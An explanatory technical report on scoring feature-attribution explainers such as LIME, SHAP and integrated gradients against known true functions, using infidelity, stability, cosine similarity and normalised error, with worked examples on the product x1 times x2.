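# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations against a known true function: infidelity, stability, cosine similarity and normalised error

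## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what does knowing the true function add?

A feature-attribution explanation gives each input of a predictive model, called a feature, a score for how much it matters to the model's output. For a model that estimates house prices, the features might be floor area, age and distance from the city centre, and an explanation of one estimate might give floor area a large positive score and age a small negative one. Analysts use these scores mostly for models that are too complicated to understand directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

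Many methods produce these scores, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. There are usually no correct scores to check the methods against, because nobody knows the exact process that produced the data. A benchmark can avoid this problem by generating data from a known formula, training a model on the data, and comparing explanations of the model with what the formula implies. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, did this with 100 equations from physics, using metrics that included infidelity, stability, cosine similarity and normalised error.

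### The formula, the model and the explanation

The generating function, f, is the formula that produced the data. A training algorithm uses only the inputs and outputs to build a fitted model, f̂, which is usually an imperfect copy of f. An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and returns one importance score per feature. It normally runs on f̂, but an experimenter who has f can run it on f as well.

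A local explanation (ψ) is a vector of feature scores for one prediction, while a global explanation (φ) is a vector of feature scores for a model over a whole dataset. The two can rank features differently, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* For example, if the function is x₁·x₂ and x₂ is zero for a given prediction, changing x₁ leaves the output at zero. x₁ then has no local effect, although it may matter a great deal over the rest of the data.

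Suppose the true function is f = x₁·x₂, and the data also contain a third feature, x₃, which does not appear in the formula. A feature that the true function does not depend on is called a dummy feature, and a correct explanation of f should normally give it zero attribution. The point to explain is (2, 3, 1), where the output is 6. For example, x₁ could be a mass of 2 kilograms, x₂ an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and the output a force of 6 newtons. Then x₃ could be anything that has no bearing on the force, such as the day of the week.

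### Explainers that measure a rate of change

Partial effects are the simplest explainer. Each feature's score is the partial derivative of the model with respect to that feature, so the explanation is the gradient. For x₁·x₂ the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0), which is (3, 2, 0) at the chosen point, so force increases with mass at a rate of 3 newtons per kilogram.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, estimates the model's behaviour near a point without derivatives. It generates variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In the original applications to text and images, the variations removed words or image patches, so each coefficient measured the effect of a word or patch being present. Aldeia and de França instead draw variations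 from a normal distribution around the point, so the coefficients are slopes. In the running example, these slopes approach (3, 2, 0) as the number of samples grows, provided the features are perturbed independently and the fit doesn't penalise complexity.

ELA, short for Explain by Local Approximation, also fits a linear regression and reads off its coefficients. Miranda Filho, Lacerda and Pappa (2020), in *Explaining Symbolic Regression Predictions*, fit the regression to the existing data points nearest the one being explained, so ELA needs no artificial inputs. But where data are sparse, these neighbours may lie far away, and the coefficients then describe a wider region than the one of interest.

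Morris sensitivity is a global explainer. It moves one feature at a time by a fixed step, divides the change in output by the step, and averages these ratios along random paths through the input space. Morris proposed the design in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, to find the important inputs of computer simulations too complicated for mathematical analysis.

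### Explainers that divide up the output

Integrated gradients come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The explainer then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages each partial derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

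ψⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. For the running example with a baseline of zero, the point at fraction α is (2α, 3α, α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives a score of 3. The dummy feature's derivative is always zero, so its score is 0. The explanation is therefore (3, 3, 0), and its scores add up to 6, the difference between the output at the point being explained and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

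*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Features join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and the explainer averages each feature's credit over every possible order. With a zero baseline, if x₁ joins before x₂, the product stays at 0 and x₁ gets no credit. The output then rises to 6 when x₂ joins, so x₂ gets all 6. In the opposite order, x₁ gets the 6. Each averages 3, and x₃ gets nothing in any order, so the Shapley values are also (3, 3, 0).

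The two explainers do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each feature half. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction over the data as the baseline, rather than zero. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and each averages 1, the average output of the running example is 1, and the Shapley values at the same point become (2, 3, 0), which add up to 5, the output minus that average. The two features tied under the zero baseline but no longer do, even though the function is unchanged. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and this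 example supports that conclusion even for a product of two numbers.

### Explainers that measure a loss of accuracy

Permutation importance and SAGE are global methods that score a feature by how much it contributes to the model's accuracy, so they need the observed outputs as well as the model.

Permutation importance is the fall in a model's R² when an analyst shuffles one column of the data, breaking that column's link with the output. R² is the share of the variation in the output that the model's predictions account for. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the effect of chance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, warn that one accurate model may rely on a variable that is unimportant to another accurate model of the same data.

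SAGE applies the Shapley rule to predictive power. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the value of a set of features as how much knowing them reduces the model's expected loss, then divides the total reduction among the features. Permutation importance removes one feature at a time, whereas SAGE considers every subset, so it accounts for interactions. In its exact form, SAGE can give a positive score to a dummy feature, which the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Such a score follows from the definition and does not indicate a fault.

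### Two correct answers to different questions

The gradient (3, 2, 0) is a gradient-type attribution, in which each score is the rate at which the output changes with that feature. The vector (3, 3, 0) is a contribution-type attribution, in which each score is the amount of the output, relative to a baseline, that is due to that feature. Both are correct for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3, 1). The gradient gives the effect of adding a little mass or acceleration, while the contributions account for the 6 newtons.

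*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, points out that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output alone. If the mass in the running example is in grams instead of kilograms, its gradient falls from 3 to 0.003 and it drops far below acceleration in the ranking, but its contribution is still 3 newtons.

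The rankings can reverse without any change of units. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x₂, yet x₁ accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. A gradient can also be zero for a feature that produced the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

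Confusing rates with contributions produces predictable errors. The contribution of 3 for x₂, if read as a rate, overstates the effect of a small change in acceleration by half. A common shortcut for turning rates into contributions multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In the running example this gives (6, 6, 0), which adds up to 12, twice the output. The shortcut is exact only when the model is linear and the baseline is zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same confusion in a regression example, where plain gradients gave scores close to one for every feature with a linear effect and did not reflect how much the feature's actual value had moved each prediction.

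The terms "local" and "global" each have two meanings. Ancona and colleagues call gradient-type scores "local" and contribution-type scores "global", and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) adopts their usage. This report uses the more common meanings, in which a local explanation covers one prediction and a global explanation covers a whole dataset. Both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0) are therefore local.

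### Scoring an explanation with and without the truth

Suppose an explainer gives the dummy feature x₃ a gradient of 0.1. The trained model may be f̂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃, in which case the score matches the model's gradient exactly and the error is in the model's formula for the force. Or f̂ may ignore x₃, and the explainer may have introduced the 0.1 by fitting a line to too few samples. An evaluator who has only the explanation cannot tell which case holds, and without the true function f may not even know that x₃ is a dummy.

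The usual tests on real data do not resolve the problem. One test alters the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measures how far the model's confidence drops, but the confidence may drop because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another measures how much of the score falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but the surroundings may also be a legitimate clue, such as the leaf a butterfly sits on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of perturbing the data from those of a faulty model or explainer. Inspecting explanations by eye is no better. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour explanations that match their expectations over ones that reflect what the model does.

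A known f removes much of this ambiguity. The experimenter knows which features are dummies, can calculate derivatives and contributions from the formula, and can generate training data without noise. Running the explainer on f also shows how it behaves when the model is perfect, so any error cannot come from a bad fit. The experimenter can also derive a reference explanation (e), the vector that counts as true, from f, for example by taking the explainer's output on f, and compare it with the same explainer's output on f̂. The drawback is that the data are synthetic, though Aldeia and de França chose physics equations partly because they describe real phenomena.

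A known function f can supply more than one true reference, so an explanation must be compared with a reference of the same type. For example, x₁·x₂ has a true gradient and, for each baseline, a true set of contributions. Comparing a SHAP explanation with the gradient would mark a correct explanation as wrong. Aldeia and de França therefore hold that SHAP scores and partial effects are not directly comparable.

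The names of the metrics need some care, because Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same one. In the sense that Aldeia and de França give them, the four metrics make these comparisons:

- Infidelity compares the change in output that an explanation predicts for a perturbed input with the change that occurs in the model.
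- Stability compares the explanation of a point with the explanations of its neighbours, and lower values mean a more stable explanation.
- Cosine similarity compares the direction of an explanation with the direction of the reference explanation.
- Normalised error (NMSE) compares the scores themselves with those of the reference, and so registers differences in size as well as direction.

An analyst can compute infidelity and stability for any fitted model just by querying it, even when the model was trained on real data whose generating function is unknown. Cosine similarity and normalised error require a reference explanation.

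## How is a true explanation obtained from the known function?

A known function has several correct explanations, including its gradient and the feature contributions relative to each baseline. Cosine similarity and normalised error compare an explanation with a single reference vector, so the evaluator has to choose one, and the choice affects which explainers score well.

Researchers have built reference explanations in four main ways. They run the explainer on the known function, take the gradient or the rules of an artificial classifier, read contributions off a model that is a sum of separate terms, or change one feature and record how the output changes.

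### Running the explainer on the formula

Aldeia and de França run the explainer under test on both the generating function f and the fitted model f̂, and treat its output on f as the reference. This avoids choosing a definition of importance. Because the reference and the explanation come from the same explainer, they have the same units and baseline. The approach also works for permutation importance and SAGE, whose scores depend on the data as well as the formula and are hard to derive by hand.

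For the earlier faulty model f̂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ at the point (2, 3, 1), the reference partial effects are (3, 2, 0) and the explanation is (3, 2, 0.1), so the comparison reveals the mistake. For SHAP, with the average prediction as its baseline and independent features that all average 1, the reference and the explanation are both (2, 3, 0). They match despite the model's error because x₃ is at its average and so contributes nothing relative to the baseline. If x₃ were 5, the explanation would give it 0.4 and the reference would give it 0, so the comparison would reveal the mistake.

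A higher score for SHAP at this point therefore does not make SHAP the better explainer. Aldeia and de França claim only that the comparison measures how much information an explanation loses because the regression model is imperfect. An explainer's own errors can also cancel out, since they may affect both the reference and the explanation. If the explainer draws random samples, as LIME does, the reference will also vary a little from run to run.

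### Differentiating a synthetic classifier

A reference can also come from outside the explainer under test. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated artificial classifiers for which the reason for each decision is known by design. If a classifier follows a rule such as "heavy load when x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 2", the responsible features are those in the rule. If it follows a formula, the reference is a gradient. Guidotti was an early user of cosine similarity to compare explanations with such references.

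The open-source library teex implements the formula version. It builds a random expression by adding terms such as x₁², sin(x₂) or x₁·x₃, and puts an input in class 1 if the expression is positive and in class 0 otherwise. To get the reference explanation, the code finds the nearest data point in the opposite class, then finds the point in the input's own class that is nearest to that one, and takes the gradient there rather than at the input. This point usually lies close to the boundary between the classes, where a small change can reverse the decision.

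For example, suppose a classifier tests whether a force exceeds 5 newtons, using the expression x₁·x₂ − 5. The point (2, 3, 1) has a force of 6, so it falls in class 1. Suppose its nearest neighbour in class 0 is (1.8, 2.5, 1), with a force of 4.5, and the class 1 point nearest to that neighbour is (2, 2.6, 1), with a force of 5.2. The gradient at this last point is (2.6, 2, 0). The exact gradient at the original point is (3, 2, 0), so an explainer that returned it would have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with (2.6, 2, 0). The difference is small here, but it would grow for inputs further from the boundary or for more sharply curved formulas.

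The code then rescales each feature's scores, across all the explained points, to run from −1 to 1. If the slopes for x₁ ran from 1 to 5 and those for x₂ from 1 to 3, the scores 2.6 and 2 would become −0.2 and 0. Both features raise the force, but x₁ now has a negative score and x₂ appears to have no effect. An evaluator would have to rescale the explanations in the same way before comparing them with the true scores, and the signs would no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

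Even without the rescaling, a gradient is a rate of change, not the amount a feature adds to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) survey earlier evaluations in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* and put Guidotti's method among those that estimate contributions inexactly, through a proxy. They wanted a reference that gives each feature's exact contribution.

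### Reading contributions off an additive model

Carmichael and Scheirer get exact amounts by restricting the test to models that are sums:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

Each term, called an effect, uses one or more features and cannot be split into a sum of smaller terms. Its value at a point is its contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. For example, let F = x₁·x₂ + 4·x₃, so that x₃ is no longer a dummy. At (2, 3, 1) the output is 10, of which 6 comes from x₁ and x₂ together and 4 comes from x₃. This reference explanation needs no baseline or sampling.

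The explainers report their scores in other forms, so these must be converted first. LIME standardises each feature before fitting its linear model, replacing x with z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore divide LIME's coefficient θ by σ to recover the coefficient for the original feature, then multiply by the feature's value to get its contribution. Suppose x₃ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 4·x₃ equals 4 + 2z, so LIME's coefficient is 2. Dividing by 0.5 gives 4, and multiplying by x₃ = 1 gives the correct contribution of 4. Without the conversion, LIME's coefficient of 2 would be wrongly counted as an error.

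SHAP scores are relative to the average prediction, so a term's average must be added back to get its contribution. For the term 4·x₃, the feature is at its mean when x₃ = 1, so its SHAP score is 0. Adding the term's average over the data, which is 4, gives the correct contribution of 4. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that earlier studies used the raw coefficients of a linear regression as the truth for both LIME and SHAP, although these coefficients are not suitable for either method.

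#### Matching effects that share features

There is still a mismatch when features interact. The model has one contribution of 6 for x₁ and x₂, while the explainer has a separate score for each. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, finds the smallest groups within which the two can be compared:

1. It lists the model's effects on one side and the explainer's effects on the other.
2. It links any two effects that have a feature in common.
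3. It treats each connected set of effects as a group.
4. It compares the total contribution in each group, or compares the effects one by one if both sides of the group contain the same effects.

In the example, x₁ and x₂ form one group, and x₃ forms another. SHAP's scores of 2 and 3 for the interacting pair add up to 5. The average of x₁·x₂ is 1, and adding it back gives 6, which matches the model.

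Grouping avoids having to divide the 6 arbitrarily, but it makes the test less demanding. Scores of 100 and −94 would pass as easily as 3 and 3. Groups can also merge when effects share a feature. If one effect uses x₁ and x₂ and another uses x₂ and x₃, all three features end up in one group, and the test checks only their total. In the extreme case, an explainer could score perfectly by assigning the entire output to a single effect of all the features, which would not explain how the function uses them.

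Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report how well the groups match, with a measure called MaIoU. For each link, they divide the number of features that the two effects share by the number that appear in either. They average these ratios within each group and then across groups. The model's joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is linked to the explainer's separate scores for x₁ and x₂. Each link shares one of two features, so both get 1/2 and the group averages 0.5. The group for x₃ gets 1, so the overall value is 0.75.

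#### What the additive test found

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were dummies, and with interactions among up to three features. They ran five explainers directly on the formulas, so no training error could affect the results. Besides LIME and SHAP, the explainers were:

- PDP, which averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature at a chosen value.
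- MAPLE, which uses an ensemble of decision trees to choose and weight the data for a local linear model.
- SHAPR, a version of SHAP that takes account of dependence between features.

They measured errors by cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity and depends only on direction, and by Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two vectors and also depends on their size. SHAP was closest to the reference on both measures, but LIME and MAPLE swapped places between them. Errors grew for all the explainers as the number of features rose and as interactions became more numerous or involved more features.

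The averages cover different sets of formulas for different explainers. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. Some explainers failed because they evaluated a formula at inputs where it has no real value, such as the logarithm of a negative number, and others ran out of time or memory. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew because it succeeded only on the simpler large formulas.

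Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on four real data sets: Boston house prices, reoffending risk (COMPAS), home-equity loans (FICO) and shrunken images of handwritten digits (MNIST). The models were neural networks, including a convolutional one for the images, and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves. Nobody knows the function that generated such data, so the reference explanation comes from the fitted model, whose terms can be inspected separately. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explanations and this reference, where 0 means they point in the same direction.

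| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
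| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP leads by a large margin, but the choice of reference gives it an advantage. When the function is a sum of effects, exact SHAP scores within a group always add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Once the evaluator adds the average back, any remaining error comes from SHAP's approximations, such as its use of a limited sample of background data. LIME's scores may not add up this way. Even if LIME recovers the local slopes of x₁·x₂ perfectly, multiplying them by the feature values gives a total of 12 for a contribution of 6. The missing −6 is in the intercept of LIME's linear model, which is not assigned to any feature. Some of LIME's and MAPLE's error may therefore come from converting slopes into contributions.

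Some failures matter despite that objection. One feature in the Boston data encodes the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to estimate prices. MAPLE failed to detect the effect, LIME recovered little more than the average effect, and SHAPR's estimates were noisy. An analyst who relied on any of them could have missed how the model used race. All five explainers, including SHAP, gave at least a few contributions the wrong sign in their worst explanations of the digit images.

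The results also show that accurate totals are not reliable evidence of correct individual scores. Contributions should add up to the prediction, so explainers are commonly checked for this. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers by how accurately their scores added up to the prediction and by how close the scores were to the reference. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 1.0 for the COMPAS neural network to 0.2 for the FICO GAM.

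### Changing one feature and recording the output

Most trained models are not sums of small terms that an evaluator can inspect. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead intervene on the input. They alter one component, run the trained model again, and record the change in its output as the true importance of that component:

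gⱼ = f̂(x) − f̂(x with component j altered)

The idea comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which an experimenter can remove a beak or a wing and see how much the classifier's score falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the model has already seen images like the altered ones.

The reference therefore describes f̂ and not the generating function. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect what the model does, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. They add that a reference fixed by the data-generating process may not match the model's behaviour. They also argue that Guidotti's earlier classifiers can test only explainers that work from inputs and outputs, because these classifiers contain no trained model.

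For tabular data, the researchers used three features, each taking evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 in 100 steps. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds a threshold:

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a neural network on these labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect). To find a feature's true importance at a point, they lowered the feature by one level, or 0.01, and recorded the fall in the network's output. Because the altered point is still on the grid, they avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs and don't have to choose a baseline such as zero.

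The researchers compared explanations with this reference using a similarity measure that treats both sets of scores as distributions. It takes the smaller of the two scores for each feature and adds these up, so 1 is a perfect match. The Gradient explainer, which returns the absolute value of each partial derivative, scored 0.980. LORE, a rule-based explainer that the researchers adapted to produce feature scores, scored 0.784. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both measure from a baseline, scored 0.642 and 0.636. Kernel SHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, scored 0.601, and LIME scored 0.560.

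These results are weaker evidence of the explainers' quality than they appear to be. A step of 0.01 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reference is close to 0.01 times the gradient, and comparing the scores as distributions removes the factor of 0.01. Gradient therefore scored 0.980 largely because it was compared with a close approximation of itself. In the running example, lowering x₁ from 2 to 1.99 reduces the force by 0.03, and lowering x₂ from 3 to 2.99 reduces it by 0.02, so the reference would be (0.03, 0.02, 0), exactly one hundredth of the gradient (3, 2, 0).

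A correct contribution-type explanation can score badly on the same test. In the weighted sum of sines at (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the sine for x₁ has nearly levelled off, so x₁ accounts for only 23% of the total slope, although it supplies 65% of the sum. The exact contributions from a zero baseline would score 0.58 against the exact slopes, close to the scores of integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, which both used a zero baseline. LIME also set features to zero in this experiment, so its coefficients measured the effect of a feature's presence rather than a slope.

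A larger intervention would have produced a different true explanation. In the running example, setting x₁ to zero removes all 6 newtons, and so does setting x₂ to zero, which gives a reference of (6, 6, 0). The researchers' experiment with bird silhouettes, in which they removed whole body parts, fits this account. Gradient scored 0.378 and integrated gradients 0.380, so Gradient lost the advantage it had on tabular data. But the images differ from the tabular data in many other ways, so the size of the intervention may not be the only reason.

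Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the nine explainers they tested across images, tables and time series was consistently faithful. A more cautious conclusion for the tabular data is that Gradient measures the effect of a small change well and the other explainers mostly measure something else.

### What other benchmarks treat as true

Other benchmarks also differ in what their reference explanations describe. OpenXAI and XAI-Bench both include tests on synthetic tabular data, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues group them with methods that fix each feature's relevance when generating the data, independently of the trained model. XAI-Bench also scores explanations by their distance from true Shapley values, a contribution-type reference that varies from point to point. XAI-Units (2025) pairs data sets with models whose internal mechanisms are known in advance, such as an interaction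 between two features, so its reference describes the model.

Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, also start from the model, which predicts flight take-off delays. They multiply each feature's value by a weight derived from the model's parameters, then scale the results so that they add up to the prediction. If x₁ and x₂ had equal weights and x₃ had none, this method would give (2.4, 3.6, 0) for the running example. The total is correct, but the split assumes that one weight per feature is adequate for every prediction, which is not true of a product.

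Image benchmarks often use a simpler kind of ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) reviewed 16 of these benchmarks in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*. In 12 of them, a model learns to detect an element of the image, and a correct explanation should highlight that element. For example, Guidotti's image generator inserts a pattern into half of the images, the classifier looks for the pattern, and the pattern's pixels are the reference. The equivalent for x₁·x₂ would be (1, 1, 0), which identifies the dummy but does not show whether (3, 2, 0) or (3, 3, 0) is correct.

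The reviewers found no consensus among the 16 benchmarks about which explainer is best. They suggest that performance depends on the model and the data set, and note that the evaluations are sensitive to their design assumptions. One such assumption is the choice of reference, which can put an explainer at the top of a ranking, as the tabular test above shows.

All four constructions count a feature as important if the function uses it, but some researchers disagree. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of benchmarks for non-linear problems, requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the target, or a link to it by construction. This rules out suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target on their own but help a model to remove noise from another feature. For example, a model could calculate the mass of a liquid as x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the mass of the full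 bottle and x₂ is the mass of the empty bottle. If the mass of the empty bottle is unrelated to the amount of liquid, x₂ has no association with the target, although the calculation would fail without it. The gradient is (1, −1), but x₂ should get zero under the *XAI-TRIS* definition. The correct gradient would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with a reference of (1, 0).

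## What does infidelity measure, and how is it computed?

Infidelity measures the error in using the feature scores to predict how the output changes when the features change. It needs no reference explanation. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was exact, and higher values are worse.

Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the mean squared error of these forecasts:

INFD = E[(pᵀψ − (f(x) − f(x − p)))²]

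The perturbation p is a vector of amounts to subtract from the features. The product pᵀψ is the sum of each amount times its feature's score, and it is the predicted fall in the output. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − p). E is the average over perturbations drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. In most applications, f is the fitted model f̂. The examples below use the true function x₁·x₂ at the point (2, 3, 1), except where they mention a fitted model.

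The definition generalises completeness, the property that the features' scores add up to the difference in output between the input and a baseline. Ancona and colleagues had already extended that idea to subsets of features. They set many subsets to zero, one at a time, and calculated the correlation between the sum of each subset's scores and the resulting fall in output. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, which is easier to minimise, and allowed any kind of perturbation.

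### Estimating the average by sampling

For a trained model the average seldom has an exact formula, so evaluators estimate it from random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling. The software library Captum, which documents its version in Captum's *Metrics*, follows these steps:

1. Take the finished explanation ψ of the point x.
2. Draw a perturbation p from the chosen distribution.
3. Run the model at x and at x − p, and subtract the second output from the first.
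4. Multiply p by ψ, feature by feature, and add up the products.
5. Square the difference between the results of steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 and average the squares.

Suppose the draw is p = (0.1, −0.05, 0.2). The perturbed point is (1.9, 3.05, 0.8), where the force is 5.795 newtons, a fall of 0.205. The gradient (3, 2, 0) predicts a fall of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, with a squared error of 0.000025. The contributions (3, 3, 0) predict a fall of 0.15, with a squared error of 0.003025.

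The number of draws varies widely. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 per explanation, as did *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022). *FRInGe* (2026), which proposed a variant of integrated gradients, used 50 per image. Captum and Quantus, another evaluation library, both default to 10.

Ten draws can be far too few. If p is Gaussian, the gradient's squared errors in the running example vary so much that an average of 10 has a standard error of about 89% of the true value. With 1,000 draws, the standard error falls to about 9%. Using the same draws for every explainer makes comparisons less noisy, but each score still has sampling error.

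### Why infidelity is not a measure of stability

Aldeia and de França classify infidelity and stability as measures of robustness, and write that high infidelity means the explainer "changes more abruptly" when the input changes slightly. *FRInGe* also lists infidelity under local robustness, but describes a low value as a sign of local faithfulness.

The second description is correct. The explanation ψ in the formula is the one for the original point x, and it stays the same for every perturbation. The evaluator recalculates only the function's output, so infidelity does not measure changes in the explanation. Gevaert and colleagues list it among the metrics that need only a finished explanation, whereas a metric of how much explanations change has to rerun the explainer at other points. Subhash and colleagues and Quantus classify it as a measure of faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement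 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise interprets the scores as predictions of the change in the model's output.

Two explainers for the function x₁·x₂ show how infidelity differs from stability. The first returns (3, 2, 0) for every input, so its explanations never change. Under independent Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1, its infidelity is 0.0001 at (2, 3, 1), where (3, 2, 0) is the true gradient. At (5, 1, 1), the true gradient is (1, 5, 0), and the explainer's infidelity rises to 0.1301. The second explainer returns the exact gradient, so its explanations change from point to point, but its infidelity is 0.0001 everywhere.

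The two properties have a weaker connection. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an explanation changes much faster than the function around a point, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. They also found that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over neighbouring points, can improve both. But an explanation can be perfectly stable and still make poor predictions.

### One example, two opposite rankings

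For the running example, the average can be worked out by hand. The fall in output is

6 − (2 − p₁)(3 − p₂) = 3p₁ + 2p₂ − p₁p₂

The gradient predicts 3p₁ + 2p₂, so its error is p₁p₂, the interaction between the two changes. This term is tiny when both changes are small. If the perturbations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, the mean squared error is the mean of p₁²p₂², which is σ⁴, or 0.0001.

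The contributions (3, 3, 0) predict 3p₁ + 3p₂, so their error is p₂ + p₁p₂. The mean square of this error is σ² + σ⁴, or 0.0101, about a hundred times the gradient's score. Most of it arises because infidelity treats acceleration's contribution of 3 as a rate, when the true rate is 2.

Now suppose there is only one perturbation, which moves the input to a baseline of zero. Then p = (2, 3, 1) and the output falls by 6. The gradient predicts a fall of 3·2 + 2·3 = 12, so its infidelity is (12 − 6)² = 36. Dividing each contribution by the value of its feature gives (1.5, 1, 0), which predicts a fall of 1.5·2 + 1·3 = 6 and has an infidelity of 0.

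| Explanation | Gaussian perturbations, σ = 0.1 | Jump to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (3, 2, 0) | 0.0001 | 36 |
| Contributions (3, 3, 0) | 0.0101 | 81 |
| Contributions divided by inputs (1.5, 1, 0) | 0.0326 | 0 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0.1301 | 36 |

The gradient is best for the small perturbations, but for the jump it does no better than an explanation that gives every feature a score of zero. The slope at (2, 3, 1) describes the effect of small changes well but overstates the effect of removing the features altogether, because the function flattens as mass and acceleration shrink.

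### Contributions have the wrong units

The score of 81 does not fairly assess the raw contributions, because the formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature. This suits a gradient, but a contribution is already in newtons, and multiplying it by kilograms gives a quantity that is not comparable with a change in force. In the jump to zero, the contributions (3, 3, 0) correctly add up to 6, but the formula gives a prediction of 3·2 + 3·3 = 15.

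One remedy is to divide each contribution by the distance between the feature and its baseline, which gives (1.5, 1, 0). Captum instead divides the perturbation by that distance, which is equivalent. For the jump to zero, the perturbation becomes (1, 1, 1), meaning that each feature is removed entirely, and the prediction is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. If the baseline is the average input (1, 1, 1), the SHAP scores are (2, 3, 0) and the distances are (1, 2, 0). The third distance is zero, so Captum divides by 1 there to avoid an undefined result.

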